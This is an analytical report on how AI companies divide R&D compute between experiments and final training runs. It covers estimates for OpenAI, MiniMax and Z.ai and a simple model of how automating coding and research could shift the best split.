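# How automated AI research and continual learning could shift AI companies' compute from experiments to training

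## What counts as research compute and what counts as training

AI companies develop their models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Some of those chips train the models that a company will sell or use. Others run experiments, which researchers use to learn which methods work, without keeping the resulting models. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for the coming year and must divide them between experiments and training its next model. Using nearly all of them for experiments would teach the company a great deal but leave it with a weak model, while using nearly all of them for training would allow an enormous training run but with last year's methods.

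The best split of compute between experiments and training may depend on how much of the research AI systems do. They already do some of the coding, and they may come to choose the experiments too. The split may also depend on whether models keep learning from their own experience after release, which researchers call continual learning. Until now, models have mostly stopped learning at release. Either change could shift compute from experiments to training, but the terms need care because companies, regulators and outside researchers draw the line between research and training in different places.

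### Compute and the stages of training

Compute is the calculation that chips do. One can measure it in chip time or by counting individual operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, uses FLOP as its unit for the compute used to train a model.

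The research group Epoch AI made such a count for the original transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend. Passing one token (a word or piece of a word) through the network takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP), and training on that token takes about three times as many. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a million times as much.

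Training happens in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is any training that follows, such as training on worked examples of good answers. One important kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

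Inference is running a trained model to get output without changing its weights. Companies use inference to serve customers and to generate synthetic data, which is model-written text for a model to train on.

### Five uses of a company's chips

| Use | What the chips do | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Pretrain and post-train a model that the company releases or puts to work | A usable model |
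| Experiments | Carry out trial runs, most of them small | Knowledge of what works |
| Synthetic data generation | Run existing models to write training material | Data |
| Agent compute | Run AI systems that write code, design experiments and interpret results inside the company | Research labour |
| Deployment compute | Run models for customers | Revenue |

Everything in the table except deployment is R&D compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, uses nearly the same list but adds monitoring, in which a model that takes less compute to run checks what other models write. Dean estimates monitoring as a fixed fraction of the traffic to be checked, so it can reasonably be counted with that traffic, as deployment when the traffic comes from customers and as agent compute when it comes from the company's own agents.

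These uses of compute differ in what they produce. The physical work overlaps a good deal, since experiments and final runs can use the same training algorithm and nearly all of the uses involve inference. When an agent writes the code for a trial run and launches it, generating the agent's tokens counts as agent compute, and running the trial counts as experiment compute. The trial can take far more compute than the agent.

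The training share is the fraction of compute that trains models for use, and its value depends on which compute is counted in the total. Suppose a company uses 20 per cent of its chip time for final training runs and a third to serve customers. Final runs then make up 30 per cent of its R&D compute, which is the two-thirds not used for customers. If its customer business doubles on the same stock of chips, training's share of all compute may well fall, even if researchers divide the remaining compute in the same proportions as before.

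Press reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending gave separate figures for "training" and "research" compute, but Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI distinguished the two, so it combined them into one R&D total.

### Where the line is hard to draw

Before a large run, a company will often train smaller models on the same recipe, to catch problems while they are still cheap. People in the field call these derisking runs. They look like training, and they serve the next model directly. Epoch AI nevertheless leaves them out of its estimates of final training runs, and the European Commission likewise separates the large pretraining run from the smaller experimental ones that may come before it. That seems right. The company keeps the lesson and throws the small model away, which makes the rehearsal an experiment. (If the company later decides to sell the small model after all, the same run becomes a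 final training run. This is a bit awkward, but any definition that looks at the product will have the problem.)

Large models that are never released are harder to classify. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, counts their training as exploration. This is reasonable for a model that is shelved because it disappoints, since training it was an experiment, however large. But a company can also use a model internally without releasing it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distillation, which means training them to imitate the outputs of a larger model, in this case the unreleased Behemoth. An in-house model that writes research code is also useful without being released. The training of such models belongs with the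 final runs because the company uses them.

Outsiders can mostly count only the models they can see, so their estimates of the training share will tend to be somewhat low by this definition. Denain and Wu doubt that privately sold models change their own figures much, because companies probably make them by giving a public model's base a little extra training. But the underestimate could grow if companies start keeping their best models for their own research, as Dean expects leading companies to do.

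Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because most of its chip time can go to generating attempts, which is inference. A log of chip activity might look more like serving customers than training. Erben and colleagues propose a workable rule for regulators, which is to count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in deployed models. Generating attempts counts under this rule because training updates the weights based on the attempts' scores. Some setups use a separate reward model to do the scoring. Training that model is a less clear case, but it can reasonably be counted as part of the run because it has no other purpose.

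The same rule also covers synthetic data, which the EU includes in its count but Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates of training compute. The choice can matter. For the language model phi-4, generating synthetic data came to about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. If a company trains several models on one batch of synthetic text, counting that text separately avoids having to decide which model's total should include the compute. But the distinction is rather thin, because a solved maths problem counts as training if the model wrote it during its own reinforcement learning and as synthetic data if another model wrote it earlier.

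A company may keep training a model after releasing it. The European Commission treats the large pretraining run as the start of a model's lifecycle and counts any further development by the provider, before or after the model goes on sale, as part of the same model. Another firm that modifies the model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

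For the training share, it makes sense to count the added training when it happens, without counting the original run again. Denain and Wu do much the same when a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. But the word "final" describes a training run less well as updates become more frequent, and Erben and colleagues already find it hard to say when an updated model is a new one. If a model's weights changed every day in response to its work, there would be no final run, but the growing total would still be compute that trains a model for use.

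### Money, chip hours and FLOP

A company can spend a fifth of its money on final training runs and a third of its FLOP. Denain and Wu convert between the two measures with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. At 30 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 940,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure Denain and Wu use. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $1.9 million. At 10 per cent utilisation, the same run needs 2.8 million chip-hours and costs $5.6 million.

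Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final training runs. Jobs fail, people debug them, and chips sit idle between trials, whereas engineers work hard to keep a final run's hardware busy. For example, if final runs take 20 per cent of R&D chip-hours at 30 per cent utilisation, and the rest of R&D runs at 15 per cent, final runs account for a third of the FLOP.

Reinforcement learning uses less of the chips' peak speed than pretraining does, because it involves generating a lot of text. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, which suggests how uncertain these numbers are. As reinforcement learning makes up more of a final run, the run's share of FLOP will exceed its share of money by less, and could even fall below it.

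Shares of compute are the same in money as in chip-hours if every chip costs the same per hour. They differ if, for example, a company trains on its newest chips and runs experiments on its older ones. Money or chip-hours is the more natural measure for deciding how to use next year's 100,000 chips, because that is what the company gives up when it chooses one use over another. FLOP is a better indicator of what the resulting model can do.

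### Automation and effective compute

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, calls an AI an automated coder when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With an automated coder, a researcher could ask for a test of a new training method at six model sizes and get the results without an engineer touching the code.

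Automated AI research also covers the rest of the job. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes systems that handle the whole development cycle, from framing research questions to testing and refining the new AI. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) sets the threshold at a system that could plausibly build its own successor. Such a system would decide for itself to test the new training method, and might abandon it after two model sizes because the results already looked poor.

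An automated coder may still lack research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. One can measure taste by how much a researcher learns per unit of experiment compute. A researcher who learns from ten runs what a colleague needs forty runs of the same size to learn has four times the taste by this measure. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and research taste separately. In the model, automating coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, while automating taste improves the choice of experiments and what the company learns from them.

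Successful experiments raise software efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields relative to some base year. If this year's methods reach with 10²⁴ FLOP what last year's needed 4 × 10²⁴ to reach, software efficiency has risen to 4, taking last year as 1. Effective compute multiplies the two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with this year's methods therefore has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute as the training compute that the old methods would have needed to reach the same capability. The number depends on the test used to measure capability. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own model, and adds that it is getting harder to treat training compute as a single quantity that determines what an AI system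 can do. Still, the formula shows that the company with 100,000 chips must choose between using them for experiments, which raise software efficiency, and for final runs, which supply the training compute that software efficiency multiplies.

### Two separate claims

One claim is that automating coding, and then research as a whole, raises the training share of R&D compute above what it would be if people still did the work. The other is that continual learning raises that share further, because models already in use would keep using training compute. The second claim could hold even if the first fails. If automated researchers used every spare chip for experiments, a company whose models kept learning could still do more training than it would have if those models had stopped learning at release.

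Forecasts disagree about how automating research will change the split of compute between experiments and training. Dean expects experiments to take a larger share and training runs a smaller one, reasoning that a company with abundant automated research labour will be short of chips to run experiments on. Dean marks the section containing this prediction as a best guess, not an informed forecast.

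## How AI companies divide their compute today

Dean predicts that experiments will take a larger share of compute, starting from a guess that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for training runs as for experiments in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. Training's share could grow several times over if Epoch AI is right, but it cannot gain much at the expense of experiments if training already has most of the compute, as Dean guesses.

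### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI started from press reports in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI rented nearly all of its chips in 2024, so its cloud bill is a fair measure of the compute it used. The reports put its spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a larger cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the share was half the cost, which brings research compute to $2 billion and total R&D compute, including training, to $5 billion.

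Epoch AI then estimated the cost of each model's final run. GPT-4.5's was by far the largest. Satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, along with other evidence, suggested that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time) for 90 to 165 days. Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and mid-range values for all three figures give about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. GPT-4o probably took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $19 million to $94 million at 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of spending on R&D compute.

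This estimate could be off by a factor of about two. If every input were at the top of its range, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of R&D compute spending. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, the R&D total would be $7 billion and the training share about 7 per cent. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of 2024 are projections. But it is hard to find a combination of errors that would mean most of the money went to final training runs.

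### MiniMax and Z.ai

A result from one company in one year might be a fluke. Denain and Wu could check this because MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes their final training runs easier to estimate.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Spending period | Release dates of models counted | Final runs as share of R&D compute |
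|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Spring 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The release dates run one quarter behind the spending because companies pay to develop a model some months before releasing it. The length of this lag matters when spending is rising fast. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's R&D compute in the first half of 2025 at $183 million, which would be most of the $216 million for the whole year, though the two figures may not use the same accounting. If the true lag were six months instead of three, the matching year would have much lower spending, and Z.ai's training share would be higher.

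Denain and Wu's conversion from FLOP to dollars depends on utilisation and the hourly price of a chip, both of which are uncertain. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.2 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, but $5.6 million at 15 per cent and $3. So they used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this 50,000 times. The spread of the results gives a range. Each round applies the same utilisation and price to every model, because Denain and Wu reasoned that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This keeps the ranges wide, because an error in the price shifts the cost of every model in the same direction.

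The largest single uncertainty is the training compute of Hailuo 02, a video model about which MiniMax disclosed too little to pin the figure down. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a 90 per cent range of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's training share drops from 22.6 per cent to 12.2 per cent (range 6.4 to 23.5 per cent).

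That drop is somewhat exaggerated because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo used a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, the share for the company's other models would be about 18 per cent. Z.ai's figure of 12.3 per cent is slightly too high, because its R&D total covers only what the company paid outside firms for compute and omits the hardware it owns.

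### What the rest of R&D compute pays for

All of these estimates subtract the final training runs of released models from the total. The remainder includes experiments of every size, synthetic data, basic research, large models that the company never released, and the hours when rented chips sit idle because a job has crashed. The 90 per cent in the OpenAI estimate therefore covers more than experiments.

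In its own accounts, OpenAI classed $3 billion as training compute, six times what Epoch AI estimates the final training runs of released models cost. The other $2.5 billion or so therefore went to something else. Some of it was probably spent on rehearsals and failed attempts, which this report counts as experiments. Some may have gone to models that OpenAI kept for its own use, and those would raise the training share.

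AI agents now account for part of the remainder too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly publish figures on how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of its own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. If that figure covers only the compute used to run the agents, and not the experiments they launch, then agents used a slightly larger share at Anthropic that week than final training runs did at OpenAI in 2024.

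The shares would also differ if measured in FLOP instead of money. If the rest of OpenAI's R&D ran at half the utilisation of its final training runs, those runs, which accounted for 9.6 per cent of the money, would have made up about 18 per cent of the FLOP.

### Why the *AI 2027* estimate is so much higher

Dean estimated how OpenAI used its chip time in 2024, assuming that the company had an average of 250,000 H100s. In this estimate, training runs took 40 per cent, synthetic data 20 per cent, experiments 4 per cent, internal AI research assistance 1 per cent, serving customers 33 per cent and monitoring 2 per cent. The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimate, which is converted from dollars to rounded percentages.

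| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Epoch AI | Dean |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 7% | 40% |
| Other R&D | 66% | 25% |
| Customers and monitoring | 26% | 35% |
| Training runs as a share of R&D compute | 9.6% | 62% |

The two estimates are roughly the same for R&D compute as a whole. They differ on how that compute was divided, and much of the difference comes from how they define training. Epoch AI counts only the runs that produced released models, while Dean counts training runs in general, including "trying to scale to next-generation pre-training runs", which could cover many failed attempts. Dean's 40 per cent is close to the $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training, which is 44 per cent of Epoch AI's total for all compute.

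Dean's 40 per cent estimate is also larger than the workloads cited to support it. Dean describes a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months, which adds up to 650,000 chip-months. But 40 per cent of 250,000 chips for a year is 1.2 million chip-months, so these workloads account for only a little over half of the estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, they would have cost about $950 million. This is twice Epoch AI's figure for final runs, which narrows the disagreement from sixfold to twofold, and about a fifth of Epoch AI's $5 billion R&D total.

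The remaining disagreement is mostly about reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that post-training OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, took between 1 and 30 per cent as much compute as the GPT-4o models they probably started from, or at most about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dean assumes 30 per cent utilisation, so Dean's two and a half months come to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times as much. Reinforcement learning usually runs well below that utilisation, so the true gap is smaller, but probably not zero.

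Dean's figure for experiments, an average of 10,000 H100s for a year, looks too low. That would have cost about $175 million, while OpenAI reported at least $1 billion of research compute. The two figures are consistent only if most of that research compute went to synthetic data. Dean gives synthetic data half as much compute as all training runs, which seems high. Even for phi-4, Epoch AI's extreme case, synthetic data used only about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

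For OpenAI in 2024, a training share of between a tenth and a fifth of R&D spending seems easier to defend than Dean's 62 per cent. Dean projects that experiments will grow from 4 per cent of all compute to 35 per cent by late 2027, but the 4 per cent starting point probably understates how many experiments companies already run.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders by reading their papers, hearing rumours, or training on the output of their models. Even knowing that something is possible saves some searching. Denain and Wu reason that such a company should need fewer experiments and could give more of its R&D compute to final runs. Whether this is true matters here because a follower that learns from others is in a similar position to a company whose automated researchers find things out with fewer experiments.

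MiniMax fits the idea. Its training share is about twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. However, this fit depends heavily on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which does not fit the idea, and it would be lower if the total included Z.ai's own hardware. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right with three companies and such wide ranges.

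Comparing shares is also a flawed way to test the idea, because learning from a leader can make the final training run cheaper as well as the experiments. For instance, a small model can reach good results by imitating a large one. If both costs fall by the same proportion, the training share doesn't change. MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute, and Z.ai about a twenty-third. Both clearly did far less experimenting than OpenAI in absolute terms, but this could be because they had less money.

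### How GPT-5 came to need a smaller run than GPT-4.5

A year after Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI was probably spending an even smaller share of its compute on training. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the new reinforcement learning methods that produced the reasoning models of late 2024.

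Before then, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new methods made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, this cuts the cost of pretraining a model from $200 million to $20 million, while the cost of post-training stays at $2 million.

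OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as much as it could in the time it had, though it could in principle have applied the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training takes data that are slow to collect and many trial runs, which cost more on a larger model. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is cheaper to serve to customers too, though Epoch AI is not sure how much this influenced the decision.

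OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Because the flagship training run was smaller and the R&D budget was larger, the share spent on training probably fell, unless training other models made up the difference. In this case, a better method reduced the compute used in a final run while increasing the need for experiments, at least for a time.

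Epoch AI noted that developers were scaling up post-training perhaps tenfold every four months. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the compute for the whole training run, so developers can no longer get gains from post-training with little extra compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

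### What happens to training when total compute grows more slowly

Final training runs can grow faster than a company's stock of chips if the company gives them a larger share of those chips. Epoch AI raised this possibility in an essay on lead times, the time between planning a new model and deploying it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but building a data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Compute then grows more slowly because investors have to wait longer to see whether the last round of spending paid off.

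Even so, according to the essay, companies could keep scaling up training compute by five times a year for another one or two years by shifting chips into training. They could not keep up that pace for much longer. OpenAI's total compute was growing by about 2.2 times a year when Epoch AI wrote the essay, so for training compute to grow by five times a year, training's share of the total would have to rise by a factor of 2.3 each year. A company that started at 10 per cent would reach 23 per cent after one year and 52 per cent after two, and in the third year it would need more compute than it had.

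So far there has been little pressure of this kind, because total compute has grown faster than the essay assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can still grow by taking chips from other users. The pressure could come later, once they use most of the supply and can grow only as fast as chip production does.

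### Spending in late 2026

OpenAI used more of its compute for R&D than for serving customers in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the split was about even in 2025. Anthropic seems to be shifting toward R&D. Press reports compiled by Epoch AI suggest that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so about 40 per cent went to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The 2025 figures are second-hand, so some of the apparent shift may come from differences in accounting.

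Spending on compute has since grown a good deal. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has about tripled each year. But spending is becoming a less reliable guide to how much compute Anthropic has. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has been buying compute on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. If Anthropic uses the more expensive chips mainly for one purpose, that purpose will take a larger share of its spending than of its chip-hours.

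Denain and Wu hoped that the stock-market listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would allow more estimates like theirs. Anthropic's filing gives the amount spent on R&D compute, but the cost of the final runs is harder to estimate than it was for MiniMax and Z.ai, because Anthropic does not publish its models. If R&D took about two-thirds of the $8.9 billion, the final runs could have cost about $600 million in six months at a training share of 10 per cent, or about $1.2 billion at 20 per cent.

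SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is a difficult case because it also rents chips to competitors. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that tallies Anthropic's compute deals, SpaceX's prospectus records a cloud contract worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Chips rented under such a contract should count toward the customer's training share, even though SpaceX owns them.

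Better records could replace much of this guesswork. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours of every job and publish totals by type of work. In its illustration, a company with no limits on its research uses 66 per cent of its compute to make its models more capable, which is close to Dean's figure for all of OpenAI's R&D in 2024. But the paper's sample log puts a training script and an evaluation script under the same heading, "R&D". To reveal the training share, a company would also have to record which jobs produced a model it went on to use.

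## When another chip is worth more in training than in experiments

Final training runs took between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's R&D spending on compute in 2024. Whether that was too little depends on how much the company would have gained from using another chip in training or in experiments. A simple rule can estimate these gains. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and it leaves out a good deal. But it shows what the best split depends on, and why cheap coding labour could favour either experiments or training.

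### Comparing percentage gains

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, divides them all between training and experiments, and wants as much effective compute as possible. Moving a chip from experiments to training slightly raises training compute, but it also slightly lowers software efficiency, because the company runs fewer experiments and ends up with worse methods.

The size of that loss depends on an elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. Let η (eta) be the long-run elasticity of software efficiency to experiment compute. A company that always used 1 per cent more compute for experiments would then end up with η per cent more software efficiency. If training gets a share *s* of the chips and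 experiments get the rest, the best share follows in two lines:

effective compute = constant × s × (1 − s)^η

This is largest when 1/s = η/(1 − s), so the best s = 1/(1 + η)

For a company with 100,000 chips and an η of 0.5, the best training share is two-thirds. If it trains on only 20,000 chips, moving another 1,000 into training raises training compute by 5 per cent and cuts experiments by 1.25 per cent. Software efficiency falls by about 0.6 per cent, so effective compute rises by about 4 per cent. If it already trains on 90,000 chips, the same move raises training compute by only 1 per cent and cuts experiments by 10 per cent, so effective compute falls by about 4 per cent.

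The same reasoning applies to other pairs of uses of compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers a developer that can cut inference compute tenfold by using ten times as much training compute, with no change in performance. The developer then needs the least total compute for a given performance when it splits compute equally between the two, which matches the half share that 1/(1 + η) gives when η is 1.

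The rule gives a share of chip-hours or money, not of FLOP. If experiments always run at half the utilisation of training, effective compute is lower by the same factor at every split, so the best split does not change.

### From experiments to software efficiency

The AI Futures Model provides enough information to estimate η. Its equations are in the discussion under the post that introduced it, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model, coding labour and experiment compute together produce experiment throughput, roughly how much experimenting the company gets done.

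Both inputs have diminishing returns. The model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, an exponent written ζ (zeta), so doubling the chips multiplies their contribution by about 1.6. It raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, because a hundred coders working side by side achieve less than one coder with a hundred times as long. Writing C and L for the two contributions after these reductions, the model combines them with a formula that economists often use for pairs of inputs:

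throughput = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number *a* sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. The two are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if it is positive. The model's median estimate of ρ is about −0.155, which makes them slight complements.

Throughput then feeds into software efficiency, S, in two steps:

research effort = research taste × throughput

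increase in S per unit of time = S^(1 − β) × research effort

Here β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β were 0, constant effort would raise software efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) integrates an equation of the same form to show that S^β grows in proportion to total research effort so far. A company that put in twice as much effort every year as it otherwise would have would eventually have twice the software efficiency if β is 1, and about ten times as much if β is 0.3. This takes a while, because the research done at the higher rate first has to outweigh everything that came before.

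These pieces give η. When experiment compute rises by 1 per cent, its contribution C rises by ζ per cent, or 0.65. Throughput rises by that amount multiplied by compute's weight, *w*, which is compute's part of the sum inside the square brackets. Dividing by β gives the long-run effect on software efficiency:

η = ζ × w ÷ β

The value of β matters a great deal here but is uncertain. A formula in the post's footnotes implies a median of about 0.315. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, uses a range from 0.3 to 1 and describes its parameters as basically educated guesses.

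Historical data do not settle the value of β. If compute and labour start with equal weight, doubling both leads to about 0.6 doublings of software efficiency when β is 1, and about 1.9 when β is 0.3. Tadepalli's estimate for a similar quantity is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which includes both. The comparison is loose because Tadepalli counts researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers, but not experiment compute. β is hard to estimate largely because published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

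### How more coding labour changes the best split

Suppose compute and labour start with equal weight, so *w* is one half. If β is 1, η is 0.325 and the best training share is about 75 per cent. If β is 0.3, η rises to 1.08 and the best share falls to about 48 per cent. The table shows what happens when coding labour becomes more plentiful.

| Coding labour | Relation to experiment compute | Best training share, β = 1 | Best training share, β = 0.3 |
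|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Any | 75% | 48% |
| 100 times as much | Complements (ρ = −0.155) | 70% | 41% |
| Unlimited | Complements (ρ = −0.155) | 61% | 32% |
| Any amount | Neither (ρ = 0) | 75% | 48% |
| 100 times as much | Substitutes (ρ = 0.155) | 82% | 58% |
| Unlimited | Substitutes (ρ = 0.155) | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

If coders and chips are complements, having plenty of coders makes chips the scarce input. Compute's weight in throughput rises from a half to about two-thirds when labour grows a hundredfold, so an extra chip becomes more valuable in experiments relative to training. If they are substitutes, coders can do much of what the chips did, so the company can move chips into training. Researchers have not settled which case is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds strong substitutes under one set of assumptions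 and strong complements under another.

METR's model sets ρ to exactly zero, the Cobb–Douglas case. Each input then always has the same percentage effect on throughput, and automating coding leaves the best split unchanged. METR asked one of the AI Futures Model's developers why they hadn't used this case, since their plausible range for ρ includes zero. The developer replied that it implausibly implies infinite progress from infinite compute and a fixed amount of labour. METR finds this less implausible, and says the choice makes little difference to its forecast because the ratio of labour to compute changes only ten- to a hundredfold over the period.

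METR's exponent for compute ranges from about 0.5 to 0.9. If we treat this as the exponent for experiment compute, the rule gives training shares from 25 to 66 per cent, and β accounts for most of that range. Uncertainty about β therefore affects the best training share more than a hundredfold change in coding labour does.

Companies would also have little incentive to cut training's share of their chips from 48 to 41 per cent, because small changes near the best split barely affect effective compute. A company that kept 48 per cent of its chips in training after the hundredfold rise in labour would lose less than 3 per cent of the effective compute it could have had. Automating coding may need a stronger effect than these median parameters imply to change how companies use their chips.

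The hundredfold rise would also require 10,000 times as much coding labour if the exponent is 0.5, because it is a rise in L, the contribution of labour after diminishing returns. Meanwhile, the company would probably be adding chips. METR assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029. At that pace, coding labour would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year to keep compute's weight in throughput from falling. If labour grew more slowly, it would become relatively scarce, and the best training share would rise even though the inputs are complements. In METR's simulations, growth in compute adds more to research output than growth in labour.

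There is a further reason to doubt that labour and experiment compute will stay complements. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out that companies with vast amounts of labour could turn to kinds of research that need more labour and less experiment compute. The model leaves out this shift. A fixed ρ describes only the research that companies do now.

Better research taste, unlike more coding labour, wouldn't change the best split of chips between experiments and training. If the company learned twice as much from every experiment, it would get better methods, but research effort would double at every possible split, so the same split would still be best.

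This remains true when taste improves with the models themselves. In the AI Futures Model, AI research taste rises as a power of effective compute, so training a better model improves future research as well. One might expect this to favour training. But experiments also raise effective compute, and so they improve taste too. The feedback multiplies the long-run payoff from training and from experiments by the same factor, as long as taste improves more slowly than research gets harder. (If taste improves faster than that, progress keeps accelerating and there is no stable long-run elasticity to put into the rule.)

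### How forecasting models set the split

The AI Futures Model assigns fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and automated coders instead of using a rule like this one, so it can forecast the effects of a given split but not how the split would change. When a reader asked why the model didn't allocate compute optimally, one of its developers said the team had made this a low priority because they expected it to affect the results less than other things would. The developer had also become confused about what "optimal" should mean.

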